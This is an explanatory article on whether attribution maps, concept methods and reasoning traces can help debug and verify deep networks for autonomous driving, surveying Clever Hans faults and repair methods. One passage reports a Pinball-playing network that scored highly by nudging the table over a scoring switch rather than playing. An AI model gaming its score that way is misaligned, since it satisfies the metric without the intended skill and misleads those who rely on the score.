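# Can explanations of deep networks support debugging and verification in safety-critical systems such as autonomous driving?

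## What are explanations of a neural network, and what do debugging and verification ask of them?

An explanation of a neural network describes, in a form people can follow, how the network's output depends on its input. It might be a picture showing which pixels raised an image classifier's score for "dog", or a sentence giving a reason for braking when a network drives a car. Engineers want explanations to help them find faults, regulators want them when deciding whether to approve a system, and passengers may want them before getting into a self-driving car.

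The need comes from how people build these networks. A deep neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function, very often the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

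*Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) repeats a useful test of what counts as an explanation. An explanation should tell a person the main factors in a decision, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases led to different decisions.

### Three kinds of driving software

The oldest design splits driving into modules. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, other modules predict how the vehicles and pedestrians will move, and a planner chooses a path for a controller to follow. Stanley, which in 2005 became the first driverless car to finish the desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had this structure. Modules help an engineer locate a fault. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, she can check whether the pedestrian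 appeared in the list of detected objects. However, an error in one module carries over to the next, and the hand-made interfaces between modules limit the information later modules receive.

An end-to-end planner is a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. The idea dates from a small steering network of 1988, and it overlaps with the modular design. For example, UniAD, a 2023 model that *AutoDrive-R²* (2025) credits as the first to combine all the sub-tasks in one cascaded model, still has recognisable stages for perception and prediction. But engineers train the stages together, so the numbers passed between them may mean nothing to a person. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that go straight from vision to action as largely "black boxes".

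The newest kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x)),$$

where $x$ is everything that goes in at time $t$ (images, the car's own motion, perhaps an instruction), $F$ is a large network trained on both pictures and language, and $H$ is a smaller part that converts the result into an action $a_t$. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) the chip company NVIDIA describes such a model in versions from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the weights and other learned numbers). It takes pictures from several cameras together with the car's recent motion, writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes in the scene, and then produces 64 points for the car to pass through over about the next six seconds. On the road the whole computation took 99 milliseconds.

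According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces the path uses, at every layer, the stored results for the images, the car's motion and the prompt, as well as those for the written reasoning. The text is therefore one of several inputs to the path. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on the text, because a path could in principle depend very little on it.

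Nobody can check any of these systems just by reading its code. A network's code describes its layers and their order, but its behaviour depends on seven billion learned numbers, none of which is a readable rule about pedestrians. In a modular system, an engineer can read a hand-written planner but not the perception network that feeds it. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, judged that black-box systems were "not currently certifiable for safety". Testing is not enough either, because nobody can list every situation that a car may meet. Zablocki and colleagues present explanation as a "fallback solution" to this problem, which raises the question of how far engineers can rely on it.

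### Attribution methods

Most explanations of vision networks are attribution maps. An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the network's output. Researchers also call it a saliency map or heatmap, because they usually draw the scores as colours over the picture. Below, $f(x)$ is the network's score for one output, such as "pedestrian" or "brake", and $x_i$ is one part of the input $x$.

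Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at every position. The score of a patch is the drop that follows when the square covers it:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image with patch $i$ covered. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and if the ball stayed visible the most probable label became "tennis ball". This is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input made to see whether the output changes. It needs a fresh run of the network for every position of the square. There is also a worry that a photograph with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data, so that part of the drop may come from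 the strangeness of the picture.

The input gradient avoids the repeated runs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a score that is simply a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to one particular image $x$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. The map is their absolute size,

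$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

with the largest value over the three colour channels for each pixel. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, delivers all of them.

The gradient measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in a feature, which can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

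Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a route instead of taking one at the end. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for "no information", typically a black image, fades from it to the real image in a straight line, computes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the change in the pixel:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

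In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the route and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half and the input changed by 2, so the attribution is 1, the correct value. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps is within 5% of the integral. The result can be checked because the scores of all the pixels must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

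Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) supported integrated gradients with axioms rather than experiments because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a misbehaving network from a misbehaving attribution method. That remains difficult. Their claims that the method was unique also needed correction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples, and supply four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Such theorems show which method has certain properties, but mathematics can't settle whether those are the properties an engineer needs for a braking network.

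Grad-CAM works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute how strongly each map $A^k$ affects the score, by averaging the gradient over its $Z$ cells, and then add up the maps with those averages as weights:

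$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

In the networks tested, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph, so a Grad-CAM map is smooth and rather coarse. The ReLU removes every region that counted against the output, so a map for "brake" will not show what lowered the score for braking. For a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

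Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the score as a quantity to share out. The procedure starts with the whole of $f(x)$ at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. If unit $i$ sent the amount $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ during the forward calculation, and $z_j$ is everything that $j$ received, then $i$ gets back the same proportion of $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

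$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to constant terms in the network. When $z_j$ is close to zero, the fraction becomes very large, so users of the method add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which loses some relevance. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that many sharing rules keep the total constant and that these rules can produce different maps.

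Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing methods under this heading and called the result SHAP. The analyst adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score rises as each one joins, and averages over every possible order:

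$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already added, and $f(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The number of possible sets $S$ doubles with each extra feature. Even a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels, so the software has to sample the sets or use patches instead of pixels as features.

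To see what these numbers mean, suppose a braking score is $f = 3p + s$, where $p$ is the evidence for a pedestrian and $s$ is the evidence for a shiny road. Both have a baseline of zero, and in one frame both equal 1, so $f = 4$.

- Occlusion: without the pedestrian the score drops from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. Without the shine it drops from 4 to 3, a loss of 1.
- Integrated gradients: the slopes are 3 and 1 all along the route and each input changes by 1, which gives 3 and 1.
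- Shapley values: the pedestrian adds 3 whether it joins before or after the shine, and the shine adds 1 either way, so the averages are 3 and 1.

The methods give the same result because the score is a plain sum, so the effect of one feature never depends on the other. In a deep network, it can. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, which could be read as "brake only if there is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is close". With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the score is 1, and the three methods give different results.

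| Method | $3p+s$ with $p=1$, $s=1$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

All of these attributions are calculated correctly, but each method measures a precise and slightly different property of the function. Removing either input brings the score to zero, though only the smaller input was limiting it. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer the second row to the third.

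The explanation also depends on the baseline. For a weighted sum with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the distance from the average. If the average road in the data were already as shiny as this one, the SHAP value of the shine would be 0 instead of 1, even with the same network.

An engineer also can't tell from the scores whether the network's dependence on shine is a fault. Some dependence might be sensible, because cars need longer to stop on wet roads. But if the drivers in the training recordings happened to brake more in the rain for other reasons, shine might be a spurious feature, meaning something in the data that predicts the label but has no real connection to the task. The engineer has to judge this from what she knows about roads and the data.

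### Concepts, counterfactuals and written reasons

A concept-based explanation uses features that people recognise, such as stripes or a wet road, instead of pixels. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), a user collects a few dozen pictures of a concept such as stripes, and a simple classifier finds the direction inside the network that separates them from random pictures. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the output "zebra". It covers a whole class of images, while an attribution map covers a single image. Because any set of pictures will yield some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

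A counterfactual is an altered input that shows what the model would have done if something had been different. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes it as modifying a scene so that the car drives on instead of stopping. If the car in the small example brakes whenever the score exceeds 2, deleting the pedestrian would keep it from braking, but drying the road would not. With real photographs, the hard part is making the altered scene look natural, so researchers use image-generating models.

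A reasoning trace is the text that a VLA generates before or alongside its planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* presents such traces as "human-readable decision rationales" and as material for safety checks while the car is driving. The model learned to produce traces from example texts, whereas an attribution map is computed from the network by separate software.

### Debugging and verification

Debugging means finding, locating and repairing a fault in a model or its data. For this purpose, an explanation method that reveals one real fault has succeeded, even if many of its other explanations are useless or misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attribution scores although they had different neighbours, which made no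 chemical sense. This led the team to inspect the network's design, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same number and kinds of bonds always contributed equally.

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement in all the conditions it is meant for. Carmakers call those conditions the operational design domain, which covers certain roads, speeds, weather and light. For a domain $D$, the claim is "for every $x$ in $D$, the output $f(x)$ meets the requirement", so one exception makes it false. Zablocki and colleagues point out that even stating the requirement for a driving network is hard.

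A change to the braking example shows that debugging and verification need different amounts of evidence. Let the score be $f = 3dp + s$, where $d$ is 1 by day and 0 at night, and let the car brake above 2 as before. In every daytime frame with a pedestrian and a shiny road, the attributions to those two features are 3 and 1, and the car brakes. At night they are 0 and 1, and it doesn't. An engineer who is debugging needs only one such night frame to discover that the pedestrian no longer affects the score. But someone could study ten thousand correct daytime maps without learning anything about the night or seeing any sign that something was missing. Attribution maps can refute a claim of safety much more easily than they can support one, because they are local. Each map describes the network at a single input, so a set of maps leaves out whatever the chosen frames leave out.

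### Faithful and plausible explanations

So far the example has assumed that the explanation's numbers match what the network computes. Anyone can check this for a formula with two terms, but nobody can check it by eye for a network with seven billion parameters. It is therefore important to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) does. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For $f = 3p + s$, the faithful answer is 3 and 1. A map that put all 4 points on the pedestrian would be more plausible, since a good driver looks there, but it would hide the contribution of $s$, which an engineer might want to know about.

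Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help users do better at their task. They imagine a language system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. Similarly, a display in a self-driving car could help passengers judge when to worry without being any use to an accident investigator.

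Proving that a method is faithful is hard for the same reason as proving that a car is safe, because a single counterexample refutes the claim, while a proof would need a very large number of cases or even the whole space of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever pass such a test completely, and they propose degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. Such a graded standard seems right for debugging, where an engineer can check a doubtful map with an intervention and lose only some time if the map was wrong. It is much less suitable for verification, because a method may well be least reliable in the rare scenes that the safety argument most needs to cover. Plausible explanations can raise public confidence even if they are not faithful, and Zablocki and colleagues warn that developers may choose and optimise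 after-the-fact explanations to be persuasive.

The case for explanations in driving therefore depends on three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether explanations have led engineers to real faults, including ones nobody suspected. The second is whether they can help prove that a system is safe throughout the conditions it is meant for. The third is whether they make passengers and the public more confident in the car, and whether that confidence matches how safe the car is.

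## Which faults in vision systems have explanations exposed?

The best-documented fault that an explanation has exposed is a horse classifier's dependence on a copyright notice. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare systems for recognising 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, but the faulty one was a Fisher-vector model, an older design that is not a deep network. It describes small patches of a photograph by the directions of their edges, summarises these descriptions as a long list of numbers, and passes the list to a linear classifier.

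The two models scored almost the same on horses. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.5% for the older Fisher-vector model and 81.6% for the network. Nothing about the Fisher-vector model's horse score looked wrong on its own, though someone might have wondered why it was so much higher than the model's scores on cows (47.6%) and dogs (42.3%).

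The suspicion came from attribution maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's maps were brightest on the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher-vector model's maps were brightest in the bottom left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. The researchers checked the photographs and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures, which came from the same online collection. The tags appeared in both the training and test pictures, so using them raised the model's benchmark score.

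Two interventions confirmed the fault. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model classified it as a horse. These tests need only the model's output, so they don't depend on attribution maps being reliable. Researchers call this kind of failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

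The same model recognised boats mainly by the water under them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to the small, uniform training set and partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection that contains many of the same animals and objects.

### Sorting thousands of maps

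Someone had to look at the right maps to find the watermark. To make the search depend less on luck, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole class into groups.

1. Compute an attribution map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to one small size, here 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the scores that fall in each cell.
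3. Link each map to the few maps that most resemble it. With $n$ pictures, the researchers used about $\log n$ links per map.
4. Calculate from the pattern of links how many separate groups there are, and which map belongs to which.
5. Show a person some maps from each group, often with a two-dimensional plot of all of them, so that she can judge whether the group reflects a sensible way of recognising the object.

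The calculation in step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $W$ be the table of these values, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. Then $L = D - W$, and for any way of giving each map $i$ a number $v_i$,

$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2 .$$

This sum is zero only if all linked maps have the same number. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so $L$ has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which raise some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero. The analyst therefore looks for a run of very small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

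The jumps for the Fisher-vector model's horse maps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups were horses with riders, source tags in upright pictures, source tags in wide pictures, and the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. Sorting the photographs instead of their attribution maps grouped them by composition and colour and did not isolate the tags. A tag covers very few of a photograph's pixels but receives a large part of the relevance, so it dominates the map.

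SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The maps for "aeroplane" fell into unusually distinct groups, one of which had relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The team had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. The fault came from a routine step in data preparation. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the others by copying their border pixels. Photographs of aircraft often have a clear sky in the background, so the added strips were plain blue.

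To test this, the researchers filled the strips in other ways. In aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and uniform sky blue the least. In pictures without aircraft, sky-blue strips raised the score. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned it from photographs of the sky. This fault was milder than the watermark fault, since the network still relied mainly on the aircraft. But Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky could produce many false alarms.

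Another deep network in the study played the video game Pinball from the pixels on the screen and scored far above human players. Its attribution maps left out the flippers. Replays showed that the network nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. A real machine would have penalised the nudging, but the game's software never did. The maps had drawn attention to a gap between the score and the skill it was supposed to measure, not to a spurious feature.

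### Snow, hospitals and X-rays

In another famous case, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by detecting snow. The case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose by choosing 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

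The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. Participants saw ten predictions, two of them wrong: a wolf pictured without snow and a husky pictured with it. Before seeing any explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier. A little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using, but everyone had other guesses too. After they saw which parts of the pictures the classifier had used, trust fell substantially. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that the sample was small.

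This is evidence that people can read an explanation of a simple fault, which matters for debugging, but nobody discovered a fault. Later papers tend to blur the difference between deliberately created and discovered faults. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists the snow and the horse watermark together as spurious correlations in popular datasets, although the link between wolves and snow existed only because the researchers had selected the pictures that way.

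Researchers have found faults in medical imaging networks that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender describe a case, reported by Zech and colleagues in 2018, in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays based its predictions on marks specific to each hospital instead of the state of the lungs. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped the network guess the diagnosis, but the marks would not help at a hospital it had never seen.

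An experiment by Delzer and Bender indicates how much such a shortcut can reduce accuracy. They used microscope pictures of tissue from two hospitals, one whose laboratory produces pinker images and one whose images are more purple, and selected them so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. A network trained on 800 of these pictures classified 99% of the validation pictures correctly. The test set differed only in having equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital, so the hospital no longer indicated the diagnosis. On this set the network's accuracy was 55.3%, barely better than chance, and it fell to 9.2% in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

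In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington published an audit of such models in 2021. They had reason to be suspicious before computing any explanations. Data on the new disease was so scarce that often all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. Janizek, quoted in Healthcare in Europe, said this "allows an AI system to just learn to recognize datasets". Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the audit examined whether hundreds of models were using signs of disease or irrelevant features such as arrows on the images. The team concluded that doctors should not rely on such models.

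### Faults that come with a pretrained model

Many developers now download a large pretrained vision model and train a small classifier on top of it, instead of training a network from scratch. The pretrained model turns a picture into a list of numbers called a representation, which the classifier takes as input. A fault in the pretrained model can therefore affect everything people build on it. In the preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in models trained without labels for any particular task.

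The experiment recreated the situation of the early pandemic by combining 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 images from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease. A classifier built on the representation from PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes. It made no mistakes on the NIH images. On the GitHub images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the images from patients who did not have it. The test set contained only 25 such images from GitHub, so this rate amounts to about ten false alarms and is quite uncertain.

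To explain the representation itself, Kauffmann and colleagues asked why the model treated two X-rays as similar. The similarity of pictures $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the products of their representations, $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each number $\Phi_k$ for both pictures and multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

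The method scores every pair of regions, one from each image. In the example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the high scores linked text printed on one image to text printed on the other. The method found this without information about where the images came from, whereas comparing accuracy by source requires a record of each image's source. The gap in accuracy is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two collections differ in more than their printed text.

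The evidence is better for ordinary photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP, the general model on which PubMedCLIP is based, treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the corner. When the researchers added a logo to every test picture in a task with eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained without text, lost at most 0.3 points.

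All the pretrained models responded to the people holding the fish in photographs, and hardly at all to the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the pictures that included people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The accuracy of a network trained with labels fell by 2 points. The researchers attribute such faults more to the models' design and the way they learn than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is usually enough to match the crops.

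The preprint's most practical example is a factory inspection system called D2Neighbors. It compares a photograph of a product with photographs of faultless ones and raises an alarm if even the nearest is too far away, measuring distance as the sum of squared differences over all pixels. On five types of product it had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean that it found every defect without false alarms. The attribution maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but some of the relevance lay on the empty background. The researchers then split the relevance between coarse and fine detail and found that the background part came from the finest detail in the image, which has nothing to do with defects.

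If that was right, smoothing the photographs should harm the system, so the team replaced the software that shrinks them with a version that avoids jagged edges. The photographs improved, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. A carmaker that updated the software between a camera and a network could have the same problem, and tests with the old software would not reveal it.

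*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared attribution maps with outlines of the true defects. Every detector relied on the wrong features in at least some cases, though the detectors did so in different ways. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

### Comparing maps of faces

Researchers had known for some time that classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, do worse for some combinations of labels, such as blond men. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, used attribution maps to find out what such classifiers use instead. They compute Grad-CAM maps, scale each one so that its cells add up to 1, and measure how far two maps $m$ and $m'$ overlap:

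$$B(m, m') = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, m'_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{m_i + m'_i}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Identical maps score 1 and maps with nothing in common score 0. If one map lies entirely on the mouth and the other is split equally between the mouth and the eyes, the score is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

The first test of the measure used artificial pictures of birds, with control over how often water birds appeared over water and land birds over land. As the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy in the worst group fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the attribution map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The measure therefore changed in the expected direction in a test where the cause of the errors was known.

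On CelebA, the map for "wearing lipstick" should lie on the mouth, but it also covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair. Its overlap with the map for "male" was 0.94, the highest of any label. The classifier had apparently learned to judge the person's gender from the whole face. The maps for "moustache" also overlapped with those for "male" by 0.94 in pictures of people labelled as not male, but only by 0.82 to 0.84 in pictures of men. The classifier can rule out a moustache on a woman from her gender alone, but it has to look for one on a man.

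"Eyeglasses" was a false alarm. Its overlap with "male" was 0.86, although the two labels were only weakly related. Serianni and colleagues trained new classifiers for "male" on pictures with glasses only, and their maps moved from the eyes to the mouth. If the classifiers for "male" had been using the glasses, the maps should have stayed at the eyes. The two labels depended on different features in the same place. An attribution map shows a location but cannot distinguish between colour, shape and texture there.

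Serianni and colleagues also compared blond hair with wavy hair. Both labels had about the same correlation with "male", but the overlap was 0.72 for blond and 0.65 for wavy. They then retrained the classifiers on selections of pictures in which the correlation with "male" was stronger or weaker. The overlap followed the correlation closely for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues conclude that some unlabelled feature may connect blond hair with gender in these pictures, in which case balancing the numbers of blond men and women would not fix the fault. They did not identify the feature, and the eyeglasses result is a reason not to read too much into the overlap alone.

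### Repairing the faults

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied a network that detected the tennis racket in 86.6% of pictures that also contained a person, but in only 41.2% of those without one. A gradient map for one picture suggested that the person did not matter. But when the researchers covered the person, the network missed the racket, and when they covered the racket instead, the network still reported one. They therefore search for faults by hiding each kind of object in turn and counting how often the network's answer changes. Hiding the people changed the answer for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. Finding a spurious feature like this is useful mainly if someone can then stop the model from relying on it, and the simplest repairs change the data.

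The repair method SPIRE adds counterfactual pictures to the training data until the object and the spurious feature are independent. Suppose a dataset has 90 pictures with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. SPIRE removes or inserts rackets and people to make 80 new pictures for each of the two small groups, so that all four groups have 90. The edits can also become spurious features. If grey boxes covered people only in pictures of rackets, a grey box would always indicate a racket, so SPIRE tries to spread the edits evenly over pictures with and without the object.

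Plumb and colleagues report that SPIRE worked better than earlier methods on the original dataset, and that the repaired network also did better on two other datasets of unusual scenes without further training. The second result is important because most methods for making networks more robust bring no improvement on other datasets. However, SPIRE needs an outline of every object in the training pictures, so it could not have found a copyright tag that nobody had outlined.

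Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the pretrained models directly. In CLIP, they removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text, which raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 85.0%. For the factory system, they blurred the pictures before the comparison, which raised the F1 score with the new resizing software from 0.80 to 0.93 without lowering it under the old software. Both repairs took little effort because the explanation had shown which kind of information to remove.

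Other methods change what the network learns. One of the oldest, "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty during training whenever attribution falls on a region that an expert has marked as irrelevant. This is difficult if the spurious feature is a colour or has no fixed place. RR-ClArC, a newer method, penalises a direction inside the network instead. The engineer finds this direction, $v$, for the spurious feature in the same way as Kim and colleagues do for a concept. The network then trains further on

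$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification error, $a$ stands for the numbers at some layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large if a small step towards the spurious feature would change the output. A simpler relative, P-ClArC, removes the differences between pictures along $v$ altogether.

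Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with three others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's answer and shows them to a teacher. If the teacher says the true class has stayed the same, CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label. The other two use no explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the largest errors.

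The conditions were deliberately difficult. Except for the follicle pictures, each training set had 800 images, with only eight in each group that broke the spurious pattern. The table gives test accuracy for six of the nine datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. All methods except CFKD received correct labels for the spurious feature.

| Task and spurious feature | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
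|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer; hospital colour, both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer; hospital colour, one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
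| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and the methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The follicle result is perhaps the most encouraging, because the spurious feature occurs naturally in that data. However, CFKD relied heavily on its teacher, a second network trained on balanced data. This network stood in for a human expert, who would have to judge about four altered pictures for every original. Bender also helped develop CFKD. On the cancer pictures in which only one class was tied to a hospital, CFKD brought no improvement on average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

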